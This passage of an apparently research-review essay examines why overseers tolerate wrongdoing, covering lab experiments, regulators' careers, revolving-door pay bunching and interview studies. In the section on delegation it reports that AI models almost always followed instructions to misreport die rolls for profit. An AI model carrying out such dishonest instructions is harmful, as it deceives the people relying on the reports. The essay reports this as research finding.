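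Several studies have found no effect, including some with Norwegian participants, some with donations and some in which the players had reason to trust each other. Anyone who applies the 40 per cent figure to ministries or companies has to explain why those organisations should resemble the settings where the effect appears.

Overseers may also follow their colleagues' example. Hua (2025), in *I Didn't Know Either*, recruited 1,020 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants first guessed how many players in earlier experiments had looked. Hua then told some of them that 10, 30 or 70 per cent of earlier players had stayed ignorant, and told the rest nothing. All three figures were based on real experiments. All the participants then played the game themselves. Those who heard that ignorance was common were 8 to 12 percentage points more likely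 to stay ignorant than those who heard that it was less common.

Participants' own guesses about what others would do mattered more. Among those who received no figure, people who expected at least half of the others to stay ignorant did so themselves 63 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for everyone else. This might mean people copy what they expect of others, or assume others are like themselves. It might also mean they exaggerate other people's ignorance to excuse their own, and Hua designed the experiment to check this. Half of the participants knew from the start that they would make the choice, while the other half thought at first that they were only predicting what strangers had done. Only the first half had a reason to exaggerate, but both halves made the same guesses on average.

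The belief that nobody else checks may be sincere, and if so, correcting it might help. The 217 people who had expected widespread ignorance became about 20 points less likely to avoid the information when they heard that only 10 per cent of earlier players had done so. Less extreme figures didn't change their behaviour. People told that 70 per cent had stayed ignorant rated not looking as more acceptable to others, but didn't change their own view of whether it was right.

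Asking about other people may itself have made participants more careful. Only 32 per cent of those who received no figure stayed ignorant, whereas other experimenters using Prolific have found rates above 60 per cent. Hua thinks the question may have reminded people of what they ought to do, but he didn't test this.

### Officials who choose the odds of being caught

Choosers in the wiggle room game have no authority over anyone, but Boly and Gillanders (2018) gave participants a little authority in the experiment they report in *Anti-corruption policy making, discretionary power and institutional quality*. They recruited 262 people in Nairobi, mostly university students, and called them "public officials". In each round, official A and official B received a salary of 1,140 tokens each and a separate fund of 2,280 tokens for social projects. Whatever they left in the fund was doubled and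 went to a local charity. Official A could embezzle either 760 tokens or nothing, and official B could take any amount.

In two versions of the experiment, official A also chose the probability that embezzlement would be detected, from 0 to 30 per cent in steps of 5. Setting a higher probability cost A nothing. An official caught embezzling lost both the salary and the stolen money for that round. A chose 17.2 per cent on average when only B could be caught, and 10.5 per cent when the same probability applied to both officials.

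Officials who put themselves at risk therefore weakened the checks, as the personal gain explanation predicts. But a purely selfish official would have set the probability of detection to zero. One who embezzled stood to lose 1,900 tokens if caught, so a detection rate of 10.5 per cent cost him an average of about 200 tokens a round, which he could have avoided for free. Boly and Gillanders suggest that people who think corruption is wrong feel uncomfortable doing nothing about it.

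Officials who took no money in a round were also more lenient when the rule covered them, choosing 12.6 per cent rather than 16.5, even though they had nothing to fear from detection in that round. But only one official A in each of these versions was honest in all of the first 20 rounds, and most of the others embezzled in some rounds and not in others. Boly and Gillanders suspect that such people feel some sympathy for embezzlers even when they aren't stealing themselves. The experiment had too few consistently honest officials to show how such an overseer would behave.

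Having power over the checks may also have encouraged stealing. Official A embezzled in 74 per cent of decisions when he could set the probability of detection, whether or not it applied to him. He embezzled in 57 per cent when there was no detection and in 60 per cent when the experimenters fixed the probability at 30 per cent.

The payoffs explain why a 30 per cent chance of being caught deterred people no more than no chance at all. An official who embezzled at that risk could expect 1,330 tokens (0.7 × 1,900), compared with 1,140 for staying honest. Stealing pays on average until the risk reaches 40 per cent. Boly and Gillanders put this threshold at 25 per cent because they treat the 760 tokens embezzled as a third of the salary, when they are a third of the fund and two-thirds of the salary. None of the detection rates in the experiment was high enough to deter someone who cared only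 about average earnings.

Even officials who could not be caught themselves chose a probability only slightly above half the maximum. They may have thought a higher one unfair to the other player. A director with no stake in a fraud might likewise go easy on suppliers out of sympathy, a motive that none of the four main explanations fully covers. But official A decides how closely to check before anything has gone wrong, so the experiment is better evidence of why overseers set up weak inspections than of why they ignore what an inspector finds.

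### Advice that a minister would rather not hear

Dissanayake (2022) ran an experiment with real officials, reported in *Essays in Decision-Making and Organizational Behaviour in Public Bureaucracies*, an Oxford doctoral thesis. In December 2017 he added a hypothetical case to a staff survey at the Department for International Development, which then managed Britain's aid budget. The survey went to 989 people, and 536 completed it.

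The respondents had to recommend how to spend £35 million to improve pupils' learning. They saw the results of a trial that compared an improved curriculum with performance incentives for teachers. About five pupils improved for every one who didn't under one option, compared with about three for every one under the other. Dissanayake varied at random which option had the better results. One group saw only the trial results. A second group also read that the Secretary of State, the department's most senior minister, had been praising the weaker option in interviews. A third group also read that she had been praising the stronger one.

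Seventy-three per cent of staff recommended the better option when the minister was not mentioned. Her opinion made almost no difference overall, but it seemed to matter for junior staff, who were 16 percentage points less likely to recommend the better option when she preferred the other. There was no such effect among middle and senior managers. The difference between the two groups was 22 points and unlikely to be chance (p = 0.038), but the evidence for the effect on junior staff is weaker (p = 0.095).

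Junior officials did 11 points worse than usual when the minister supported the better option, which fear of contradicting her would not explain. That drop could easily be chance, but it is also statistically indistinguishable from the 16-point drop. Dissanayake suggests that any mention of a minister makes the task harder for junior staff, and that reluctance to disagree with her adds to the effect. The data fit this account, but they fit simple distraction about as well.

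The study also offers little evidence of a career incentive. Dissanayake points out that ministers have almost no say in promotions except at the very top, although junior staff may not know this. Senior staff said they felt more comfortable challenging ministers than junior staff did, but accounting for this barely changed the results. He thinks senior staff may be more familiar with the civil service code, which requires impartial advice, but he could not test this. The department may also have promoted people who were already willing to disagree.

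If the effect on junior staff is real, it matters most for how organisations filter information. Junior officials in the department drafted advice, and more senior ones cleared it on its way up. A senior official willing to contradict a minister can't do so if the draft already recommends what the minister wants and the trial results are in an annex. Dissanayake sees senior review as a possible safeguard, but adds that managers are often too overloaded to go through their staff's work.

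### Giving a machine a vague goal

People can also avoid responsibility by telling someone else what they want and not asking how it will happen. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people do this with machines. Participants saw ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for each point they reported, so honest reporting would earn about 35 cents on average and always reporting a six would earn 60.

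The first study had 597 participants. Some reported the rolls themselves, and the others had a machine do it, with one of these kinds of instruction:

- Some wrote a rule stating what number the machine should report for each roll.
- Some chose a set of examples for the machine to learn from, which could be honest, partly dishonest or all sixes.
- Some set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

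About 95 per cent of those who reported for themselves were honest. The share fell to about 75 per cent with explicit rules, about 50 per cent with examples and about 15 per cent with the dial. In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the figures for those who did were very similar.

The 15 per cent figure probably understates how honest people were. Only the most honest of the dial's seven positions counted as honesty, and someone who picked a position at random would land on it 14 per cent of the time. Someone who moved the dial one notch towards profit counted as a partial cheat. But Köbis and colleagues also analysed the reported numbers directly and reached the same conclusions, so the classification alone does not explain the decline.

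These participants had some idea of what the machine would do. When Köbis and colleagues asked a separate group what a machine would do after learning from each set of examples, the most common answers were correct. The examples and the dial gave participants deniability, because nobody had to spell out the lie. An executive who tells a pricing system to maximise profit may likewise have a fair idea of what it will do, and still be able to say truthfully that he never told it to break a rule.

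Köbis and colleagues expected more participants in the second study to delegate when vague instructions offered this deniability, but about half delegated whatever kind of instruction they could give. This suggests that people will use a convenient excuse if their work supplies one, but won't necessarily seek one out. If so, whoever decides how an organisation gives instructions to its AI systems may have more influence over the outcome than the managers who use those systems.

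When people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, they cheated much less. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for human and machine agents, and about a quarter of the instructions asked for some dishonesty. There was no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more often than humans. About half of the human agents refused when told to cheat fully, even though they were paid to comply, while the machines (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all since superseded) almost always obeyed. Task-specific prohibitions reduced the machines' cheating but usually didn't end it. A manager who gives a person a dishonest task runs some risk that they will object, and giving it to one of these machines removed most of that risk.

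### Stakes, careers and repeated warnings

It isn't clear whether the laboratory figures are too high or too low for overseers. A chooser in Hua's experiment gave up 50 cents by being fair, and an honest participant in the first Köbis study gave up about 25 cents, while an overseer may lose a post or a programme. People avoid information more when being fair means giving up more, so overseers might avoid it more than these participants did. But the harm is also larger, because a child who misses lunch is worse off than a stranger who receives 1 dollar instead of 5. Overseers also have a duty to find out, which choosers in the wiggle room game don't have.

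Players in the wiggle room game have no superior to please and no next job to think about. Dissanayake's respondents had both, but their case was imaginary and the survey was anonymous, so a wrong answer had no consequences for them. Their department's records of real projects suggest that staff did avoid scrutiny when it could affect their work. In another chapter, Dissanayake finds that officials reorganised projects to avoid a quality review that applied to those above a certain size. The officials may have feared what the reviewers would find, or just wanted to avoid months of paperwork.

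Most of these experiments also give people a single chance to look. A real overseer may get a memo in March, another in June and a complaint from a head teacher in September, and each makes it harder to claim ignorance. The second half of the Nairobi experiment came closer to this. From round 21 onwards, official A could see how much each official B had passed on to charity, and so could learn how common embezzlement was. Boly and Gillanders analyse only the first 20 rounds, because after that the officials' choices began to depend on one another. Their analysis therefore leaves open whether official A tightened the checks after seeing repeated embezzlement.

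## What regulators' records show about careers and leniency

The "public officials" in Nairobi were mostly students, with no careers in government to protect. The commissioners who regulate American electricity companies do have such careers. They serve fixed terms on state public utility commissions, which control what electricity, gas, water and telephone companies charge. Public records show when commissioners acted and when they left a company alone, and Leaver used them to test whether regulators are lenient because companies buy their favour or because they fear criticism.

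### Longer terms and more price reviews

A commission lets a company charge enough to cover its operating expenses and earn a fair return on its assets. If costs rise, the company can ask for a formal review to raise its prices. If costs fall, it has no reason to ask for one, and it keeps the savings until the commission opens a review itself.

Leaver's capture model, the one with bribes, predicts that longer terms make reviews rarer when costs fall, while her squawk model predicts the opposite.

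She followed 99 companies in 39 states from 1982 to 1990. Each served households in only one state, so she could match it with a single commission. Five of the states changed the length of their commissioners' terms, and the average term there fell from 6.6 years to 4.8. The share of companies facing a new review in those states fell from 64 per cent in 1982 to 5 per cent in 1990. In states that kept terms of six years or more, it fell from 57 per cent to just under 25. The fall was therefore about 26 percentage points larger where terms had become shorter, although this difference is significant only at the 10 per cent level.

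In her main estimates, Leaver also controlled for each company's finances, the commission's other rules, the state's politics and whether the company had faced a review the year before. Lengthening terms from five to six years then raises the probability of a review in a given year by about 0.06 on average. The increase is 0.12 for companies whose operating expenses had fallen most, and zero for those whose expenses had risen most. Longer terms did not make reviews rarer in any version of the analysis, contrary to the capture model's prediction.

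Households seem to have paid less as a result. Each extra year in regulators' terms was associated with a price about 0.067 cents lower per kilowatt-hour. Leaver puts the saving at about $20 per household a year, but she assumes the average household used 105 million BTU of electricity, or about 30,800 kilowatt-hours. American homes use only about a third of that even now, so her energy figure probably includes gas and heating oil. At 10,000 kilowatt-hours, the saving would be closer to $7.

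### Other explanations for the reviews

Prices were lower where terms were longer, which suggests that longer terms didn't simply lead companies to ask for more price rises. The yearbooks that Leaver relied on can't confirm this directly, because they don't consistently record who asked for a review.

Experience is harder to rule out as an explanation, because commissioners with longer terms have more time to learn the job and may open more reviews as a result. Leaver's best answer comes from 11 states that shortened their terms between 1976 and 1988. A commissioner whose term has just been shortened is as experienced as before but will be looking for work sooner. The rate of reviews in those states dropped immediately by about 20 percentage points, whereas a loss of experience should have lowered it gradually over several years. This is a good answer if the new terms applied to commissioners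 already in office. If they applied only to later appointments, the sudden drop is hard to explain by either experience or the need to find work sooner.

Much of the evidence also comes from differences between states, because few states changed their terms of office. Leaver also compared each company only with itself in other years. In the simplest version of that analysis, longer terms had no significant extra effect when costs were falling, but they did in a version that accounted for earlier reviews. Nobody has randomly assigned terms of office to commissions, the way researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat randomly assigned auditors to factories.

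The effect also looks too big for the model. In the earlier worked example, half of regulators are less able, and they are lenient in at most 13 per cent of the cases where their signal points to toughness. So concern for reputation could lower the chance of a review in such cases by at most 6 or 7 percentage points. Leaver's estimate for a single extra year is 12 points where costs had fallen most. Either commissioners differ much more in ability than regulators do in the example, or something besides the fear of exposure affects their decisions.

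Commissioners may hope for a job with a company they regulate. A shorter term brings the next job closer, whoever offers it, so a commissioner who wanted to please a future employer in the industry would also open fewer reviews when terms were short. Leaver's results are evidence against bribery that becomes easier as trust builds, but not against this motive. Leaver assumed that the law had largely stopped moves into the industry, but *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) cites research by Law and Long, who found that utility commissioners struggled to find private-sector work when they faced restrictions on their later jobs. If so, some commissioners without such restrictions must have been moving into the private sector fairly easily.

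### Taking less pay to keep a job option open

Kalmenovitz and colleagues looked for evidence of this motive in US federal payroll records. The law forbids senior federal employees to contact their former agency on anyone else's behalf, or to advise foreign entities, for a year after they leave. During that year, a senior lawyer who has left the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, can advise a new employer's clients behind the scenes but can't write to the SEC or meet its staff on their behalf. Breaking the law carries a maximum penalty of five years in prison.

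An employee counts as senior under this rule if their basic pay reaches a threshold, which was about $172,400 in 2021. Someone who earned $172,000 could leave in June and lobby former colleagues on a new matter in July. If employees care about such jobs, some should turn down raises that would take them over the threshold, and an unusual number should earn just below it, a pattern economists call bunching.

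The data cover the whole civilian workforce from 2004 to 2021. They contain 22 million yearly records, though Kalmenovitz and colleagues describe them as records of 22 million employees. The researchers could follow fewer than 3 million people from year to year.

For each of 166 agencies, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to the salaries further from the threshold and compared that curve with the salaries close to the threshold. They allowed for the clusters that always form at the top of a pay grade. In 33 agencies, significantly more people than expected earned just below the threshold. These agencies include the SEC, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Internal Revenue Service, but not the Social Security Administration or the Environmental Protection Agency. When the researchers repeated the test with a made-up threshold $20,000 lower, only two agencies had a significant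 cluster.

Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate that 49 per cent of staff in the 33 agencies who would otherwise have earned slightly more than the threshold respond to it. They also estimate that an employee on the margin gives up about $6,400 a year, or 7.4 per cent of the average salary, to stay below it. Most staff never reach that level of pay, and only 4.3 per cent of employees at these agencies were ever within $5,000 below the threshold.

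The SEC is a good test of this interpretation. It raised pay across the board in the early 2000s and obtained an exemption for staff whom the rule would otherwise have caught. According to *SEC to Close Revolving Door Loophole*, an article by the American watchdog group POGO, the SEC's Inspector General warned that a commissioner's adviser earning more than $200,000 could leave and immediately represent industry before the Commission. The exemption ended in April 2014. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found bunching at the SEC from 2014 onwards and none before. If a shortage of senior posts or a dislike of managing people explained the bunching, it should have appeared in both periods.

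Bunching also increased at agencies that had to write new financial rules after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, when their staff presumably became more valuable to industry. Employees who had bunched were more likely than others to leave the government. Among employees who left, those who had bunched were more than twice as likely to become lobbyists, although only about one in 500 of all leavers did. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* finds the same behaviour among congressional staff, who keep their salaries below a similar threshold in a 2007 law.

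This is the causal part of the study. The threshold leads some people to hold down their own pay, presumably because they value the freedom to take certain jobs. But people can value that freedom and still do their present job properly.

### Whether these employees are also lenient

Kalmenovitz and colleagues studied 609 SEC enforcement lawyers who earned within $5,000 of the threshold at some point between 2010 and 2017. Before 2014, there was no significant difference in enforcement between lawyers just above the threshold and those just below it. Once the exemption ended, lawyers above the threshold became more active than those below, and more likely to bring contested cases and allege fraud. Kalmenovitz and colleagues conclude that the prospect of outside jobs encourages leniency, since the lawyers whose prospects were reduced became tougher.

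This result is suggestive but much less secure than the bunching itself, partly because the lawyers could choose which side of the threshold to be on. The share just below it rose from 64 per cent before the change to 94 per cent afterwards. Those who stayed above it may not have minded the restriction because they meant to stay at the SEC and liked bringing cases. There were also very few of them, as the published percentages imply only about 60 yearly records of lawyers above the threshold after the change.

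Comparing whole agencies gives even weaker evidence. The 33 agencies with bunching have about 15 per cent fewer active paperwork regulations than the others, or about nine fewer than the average of 60, and each regulation takes less time to comply with. But these agencies are also more independent of elected politicians, and the industries that lobby them pay more. As Kalmenovitz and colleagues acknowledged in an earlier draft, bunching isn't randomly assigned across agencies, and whatever leads to it could also reduce the number of rules. An agency with few rules may also enforce all of them, so having few rules is poor evidence that its officials tolerate known breaches.

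The estimates also changed a good deal during 2023. The April figures below come from the Gupta Governance Institute's *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023), a summary of a conference presentation. The other figures come from the drafts.

| Version | Agencies with bunching | Staff who respond | Pay given up | How many fewer regulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 13 | 32% | 5% | 51% |
| July 2023 | 35 | 31% | 15% | 51% |
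| October 2023 | 33 | 49% | 7.4% | 15% |

Bunching appears in all three versions, but the difference in regulations shrank by more than two-thirds in the last version. Kalmenovitz and colleagues have since replaced the 51 per cent figure.

Other research suggests that regulators with links to industry are tougher. In *Navigating the Revolving Door*, Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang (2025) traced the careers of senior federal regulators from college onwards and found that those who had moved between government and the private sector enforced rules more strictly than those who had not. A regulator who wants to impress future employers may do so by showing how good she is at her job, much as Leaver's able regulators do. The two studies, which share an author, don't necessarily conflict. People who change sectors may be more energetic than their colleagues to begin with, and might have been tougher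 still without the prospect of another move.

### Career incentives and opposite remedies

An official's hope of a job in industry is a career incentive. Most federal employees who hold down their salaries probably have no job offer and just want to be free to accept one. If a company promises an official a job in return for leniency, such as dropping a case, that is personal gain, and it differs from a bribe mainly in when the official collects it. Either the hope or the promise counts as capture if it makes the official lenient.

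Evidence of an exchange would have to connect a particular favour with a particular employer. Tabakovic and Wollmann, cited by Kalmenovitz and colleagues, found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. This pattern looks more like personal gain than bunching does, but the firms may have hired examiners who already shared their outlook, without any prior understanding.

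People who worry about capture usually want regulators to serve short terms and to face restrictions on their later jobs. Kalmenovitz and colleagues' findings support the restrictions, since they suggest that regulators become tougher when they have less to gain from industry. Leaver, by contrast, concludes from her results that longer terms are better, and suggests appointing some older career civil servants, who have fewer future employers to impress. Italy responded to a scandal at its central bank in 2005 by limiting the governor's term to five years, and Leaver warned that this might make minimal squawk behaviour worse.

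They reach different conclusions because they assume companies have different means of influence. If a company can offer a regulator a job, a ban on taking such jobs removes a possible reward. In Leaver's model, the company can only embarrass a regulator, which a ban doesn't prevent. A ban may even make her more cautious, because she would depend more on what employers outside the industry think of her.

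A long term followed by a ban might deal with both problems, but it could discourage people from taking the job. Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues (2025), in *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection*, found that such laws reduced the number of new candidates for American state legislatures. A longer ban might also achieve little. Kalmenovitz and colleagues calculate that extending the federal ban from one year to two would reduce leniency by only 0.5 per cent, while abolishing it would increase leniency by 1.7 per cent. Employees can avoid the ban by staying below the threshold, and a longer ban gives them more reason to do so. Both estimates come from a model that assumes leniency raises a regulator's later pay, an assumption that the research on tougher regulators puts in doubt.

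Bans on future jobs also can't do much about loyalty to past colleagues, since an official who is lenient out of loyalty may not expect anything in return. McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* describes research from 2026 on how the SEC reviews company filings. The researchers suggest that professional loyalties can outlast the usual one- or two-year restrictions, though they weaken as people gain experience as regulators.

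### Banks whose accounts hid their losses

Leaver's regulators are lenient partly because outsiders rarely learn that leniency was a mistake. Outsiders also struggle to spot mistaken leniency by bank supervisors when a bank's accounts are hard to read. Gallemore (2022), in *Bank financial reporting opacity and regulatory intervention*, studied American commercial banks during the 2007 to 2009 financial crisis. He measured how long each bank delayed setting money aside for loan losses it could already expect. Regulators were less likely to close the banks that delayed, or to take severe enforcement action against them.

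Gallemore thinks regulators took advantage of the opaque accounts to put off intervening in troubled banks. Supervisors inspect banks and have information that depositors lack. If depositors can't see that a bank is in trouble, they leave their money in it, and the supervisor can wait. His data fit this explanation because uninsured depositors reacted less to a bank's performance when its accounts were opaque. The banks that delayed don't seem to have been healthier than the rest, since delay was almost uncorrelated with capital or the share of bad loans.

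The accounts may also have misled some of the supervisors. Putting off losses makes a bank's profits and capital look better, and an overworked examiner might accept the figures without checking them. This would be filtering, and nobody would have decided to tolerate anything. To rule it out, a researcher would have to check whether the examiners' own notes recorded the hidden losses before their agency decided to wait.

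Even if the supervisors did know, the association doesn't show why they kept quiet. They might have wanted to protect confidence in other banks, as in Morrison and White's model, or to hide their own earlier mistakes, and opaque accounts would help them do either.

### Superiors who rely on their officials' bribes

The records of commissions, agencies and banks show what regulators did, but researchers have to infer what the regulators knew. For *Informal Fiscal Systems in Developing Countries*, Aman-Rana, Minaudier and Sukhtankar (2023) surveyed overseers directly, as well as the kind of officials they supervise. In 2020 they surveyed 750 low-level officials in Punjab, Pakistan, by telephone, and separately surveyed 35 managers of such officials. The officials' work includes flood relief, handing out free food and making arrangements when senior officials visit.

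Of the 750 officials, 82 per cent said they provided services that the government underfunded, and all of those said they made up the difference themselves. Nearly all the supervisors agreed that officials provided these services, and 89 per cent of those supervisors confirmed that the officials paid for part of them. The payments came to about 7,400 rupees a month, or almost 15 per cent of an official's spending.

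The money officials spend from their salaries doesn't seem to cover the cost of the services. Aman-Rana and colleagues put the shortfall at 13,000 rupees a month, about a quarter of officials' wages. They checked the salaries against government accounts and concluded that bribes filled the gap. Ninety per cent of supervisors said that corruption was the reason the government provided too little money, which presumably means that the government expects officials to find the rest from bribes.

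This is the best evidence that overseers tolerate wrongdoing to keep services running. The supervisors know about the bribes and count on the services they help pay for. If they stopped the bribes, they would have to find the money for food and flood relief elsewhere. The equivalent in the school meals programme would be a director who knows that his staff take money from suppliers and expects them to buy the cooking gas with it.

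Police in India appear to work under a similar arrangement. Aman-Rana and colleagues surveyed 180 police stations in one large state and found that none received enough money for the petrol its regular patrols needed. The average shortfall was 95 per cent of the estimated cost. A newspaper reported that junior officers were "supposed to find other means" of paying. One senior officer told the researchers that women were less likely to run a station because they couldn't raise the money for things like petrol and official visits.

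Supervisors may also have less admirable reasons for leaving the bribes alone. Some of the money pays for visits by senior officials, who therefore benefit from it. Officials in Punjab covered the largest share of the cost for visits and free food, and the smallest for flood control. Aman-Rana and colleagues say this is because superiors can easily check whether a visit went well or people received food, but not whether flood defences are sound. An official who wanted to please superiors would spend money the same way.

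In Aman-Rana and colleagues' theoretical model, a politician may deliberately keep checks on corruption weak, because officials who can't take bribes will stop paying for services. Weak checks let the politician keep taxes low, which suits richer voters, who would pay most of the taxes, while the cost of bribes falls on everyone. The survey supports parts of this account, but the researchers didn't observe any government deciding to check less.

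The researchers also inferred how bribes were used from a gap in officials' budgets and did not trace any bribe to a bag of flour. Supervisors said that officials were happy to provide the services because it helped them justify taking bribes. Supervisors could use the same justification for ignoring the bribes. The government could test supervisors' motives by funding the services in full. Those who had tolerated bribes only for the sake of the services would then have no reason to continue.

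## What staff and managers say in interviews and surveys

Supervisors in Punjab were fairly willing to tell researchers about corruption among the officials they managed. People find it harder to describe what they themselves chose not to notice, but interviews and surveys are among the few ways researchers can learn how they explain that choice.

### Ignoring things without a plan

Alvesson, Einola and Schaefer (2022), in *Dynamics of wilful ignorance in organizations*, argue that staff often ignore problems without any plan from the top. They did no new interviews for the paper. They drew on published research, several decades of their own studies in organisations and what they had seen in their own jobs. They can therefore suggest what to look for, but they can't show how often staff ignore problems in this way.

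Alvesson and colleagues study employees who see signs that something is wrong and never follow them up. Many writers on the subject assume that senior managers direct an organisation's ignorance to protect its interests, with tobacco companies a common example, but Alvesson and colleagues exclude such cases, along with fraud. The employees they study may tell themselves that it isn't their job, or that senior management must know better. This is easier for junior staff, who can leave responsibility with whoever is above them. In an earlier study, Schaefer found that managers also avoided collecting information that might reveal failures or force them to make difficult decisions, partly to protect their self-esteem.

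Alvesson and colleagues sort cases by how much a person wants not to know and how hard it would be to find out.

| | Finding out is hard | Finding out is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Strong wish not to know | "Reified": staff treat a subject as taboo and would not know how to look into it | "Defensive": before the 2008 crisis, a senior partner at an investment bank doesn't examine risky securities that he is well able to assess |
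| Weak wish not to know | "Ambiguous": a new trader at the same bank sells the securities without understanding them | "Transformable": a head teacher may have doubts about some teachers but never visits their classrooms |

The head teacher example comes from a study by Hallett, in which a newly hired head went into the classrooms to check. Sarch's definition of wilful ignorance requires that a person could reasonably have found out, so it could cover the senior partner and the old head teacher but probably not the new trader. Alvesson and colleagues say that wilful ignorance is abundant in most organisations, but they count many people whom Sarch would excuse.

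Their main illustration comes from the 2020 documentary *The Social Dilemma*. In it, Tristan Harris, who worked at Google from 2011 to 2015, recalls sending 15 to 20 colleagues a presentation about the company's moral responsibility for how its designs affect people's attention. By the end of the next day, about 400 people had it open at once, and staff in every department were writing to agree with him. He later learned that Google co-founder Larry Page had heard about it in three meetings that day, but nothing happened afterwards.

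Alvesson and colleagues think Harris's colleagues were open to the subject at first, then took the silence from above as a sign that it was unwelcome and stopped wanting to know more. They admit this is speculative, since they weren't there. Harris's colleagues may have gone on agreeing with him but had neither the time nor the authority to redesign Gmail. Alvesson and colleagues also call the chief executive's silence key, which gives the top of the company a larger part than the rest of their argument suggests. But his silence could have discouraged interest even if he never meant it to.

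Bovensiepen and Pelkmans (2020) introduce a set of anthropological studies in *Dynamics of wilful blindness*. They place wilful blindness on a range from deliberate avoidance to unthinking disregard, and think people move back and forth along it. One of the studies, by Rajak, describes sustainability managers in oil companies who say they want a future for their grandchildren but accept the demands of short-term markets as unavoidable. Another, by Peluso, looks at the internal barriers that investment banks set up to prevent conflicts of interest. Analysts and investors there learn to sense what is happening on the other side without ever seeing the information, so an investigator would find no memo showing that it had been shared.

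Bovensiepen and Pelkmans also notice a bias among their fellow anthropologists, who tend to treat ignorance as deliberate when they study governments and companies, but as part of a way of life when they study ordinary people. An inquiry into the school meals programme could make the same mistake by assuming that the director schemed while the storekeeper only did what everyone did.

### Discretion and the fear of losing donors

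In anonymous interviews with U4, senior officials described how discretion becomes part of doing the job well. One said you have to classify every document in your head as you write it, from public to strictly confidential. Another said there was no such thing as "normal information", because you always think about who will receive it. An adviser recalled that government officials never told him a conversation was off the record, but he knew not to repeat it.

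Someone with these habits who keeps quiet about a suspicious contract may feel competent rather than guilty. This supports the idea that organisations can filter out warnings without anyone meaning to hide them. Some of the caution is sensible, because an early disclosure can expose a whistleblower or harm someone who turns out to be innocent, but it leaves overseers poorly informed. A senior manager at UNICEF said that only the compliance office had information on misconduct cases and that it briefed the most senior staff only when necessary. A programme manager there could therefore be unaware of a fraud in her own programme.

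In the interviews, a senior officer at a donor agency also described a more specific motive, saying that UN agencies feared a "transparency penalty", meaning that donors would stop funding them if they disclosed malpractice. This fear could equally reflect a wish to keep a programme running or a career incentive, since a manager who loses a large grant may also lose her job.

The evidence that agencies fear losing funding if they report fraud is second-hand, because it comes from a donor describing what agencies had said. Agencies also have a reason to say this whether or not it is true, since it blames donors for their secrecy. One UN officer gave limited capacity and reputational risk as reasons for caution. Funding records would be better evidence than more interviews. If donors do cut funding in response to reports of fraud, agencies that report it promptly should lose more money afterwards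 than similar agencies that report it late or not at all.

Donors complain that UN organisations report fraud late, but they may also find the delay convenient. A donor who hears about a fraud only when the case is closed has nothing left to decide and can hardly be blamed for failing to act. A Danish official told U4 that some UN organisations report cases only after they have finished investigating, too late for a donor to influence how they are handled. U4 suggests that many donors are under political pressure at home and hesitate to challenge UN agencies in public.

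### When the paperwork is part of the scheme

Requiring staff to document more of their work does not always prevent abuse. *The Corruption Game* draws on Closser's ethnographic fieldwork on vaccination programmes in Pakistan, India and Nepal. International agencies and governments demanded documentation and, in problem districts, set up a parallel UN bureaucracy to make sure that health workers did what was expected. Some staff skilfully manipulated these systems to pocket vaccination money.

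Closser emphasises that this took a lot of work, and that the official rules had created opportunities for corruption to grow. In the school meals programme, a rule that every delivery needs a signed note would lead people to buy and sell signed notes. A supplier who delivered nothing could still produce a complete file, perhaps a tidier one than an honest supplier's.

Personal gain explains why people in Closser's account pocketed the money, but not why their overseers, who may have gained nothing, tolerated it. Complete paperwork gives those overseers an excuse, since they can say they checked, and makes it easier not to pursue any doubts they have. More documentation therefore helps only if someone compares it with what happened, for instance by counting the vaccinated children.

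### Product managers who think somebody else decides

Product managers at software companies set priorities and get products ready for release. Engineers and ethics specialists have told researchers that these managers decide whether anyone acts on an ethical concern, but the managers themselves disagree. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers in the United States about their use of generative AI, which produces text, images or code. They also surveyed another 303 people on Prolific who worked in product management, mostly in the United States and Britain.

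The interviewees mostly thought of themselves as upholding standards that their superiors had set. One manager, called Peter in the study, said that a product passed through so many teams before release that he trusted his colleagues to have approved it. Smith and colleagues ask where the chain ends if engineers think product managers decide and product managers think their own superiors do. A problem can go unaddressed in such a chain because each person sincerely believes that someone else decides.

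Another manager, Jae, said that getting promoted required releasing a product, because promotions and rewards were "very tied to shipping stuff". This is one person's account, but other interviewees often said that rewards for quick, measurable results conflicted with their company's principles. In the survey, 37 per cent said that a lack of incentives made it harder to use generative AI responsibly.

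A much larger share, 77 per cent, said it was unclear what responsible use meant. This uncertainty is a serious alternative to the career explanation, since people can't be tolerating a fault if they don't know what would count as one. But the figure calls for some caution, because 27 per cent said they faced no challenges at all. The two shares add up to 104 per cent, so unless the table contains a mistake, at least 12 people gave both answers.

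Smith and colleagues then compared people's working conditions with what they said they did. The odds that someone did adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, were 14 times higher among people whose company had a policy on generative AI. This doesn't mean that 14 times the share of people did it. If 5 per cent of people without a policy did such testing, 14 times the odds would mean just over 40 per cent of people with one, which is more than eight times the share.

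Audits and testing for bias were more common where incentives were clear. Clear incentives made no significant difference to whether people protected private data, which a manager can do alone and with little effort. This roughly fits the idea that people skip demanding checks that nobody rewards. But companies that reward such checks probably also pay for the staff and tools they require. The same people also described both their company and their own conduct, so an employee who thought well of the company might have given flattering answers about both.

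The samples have other limits. Only about half of the survey respondents described themselves as product managers, and nearly a quarter worked in product marketing. Google funded the research, and a large Californian technology company sent out the call for interviewees, with a promise that it wouldn't see the data. Some interviewees then recommended others, so the group may have included more people with an interest in responsible AI than a random sample would.

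### Leaders who choose the more profitable model

Junior staff sometimes report a fault to someone who could correct it. For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) used their own professional networks to find and interview 15 professionals in Ireland and Britain, who worked in areas such as data analysis, cyber security and customer support. Six mentioned a conflict between fairness and profit.

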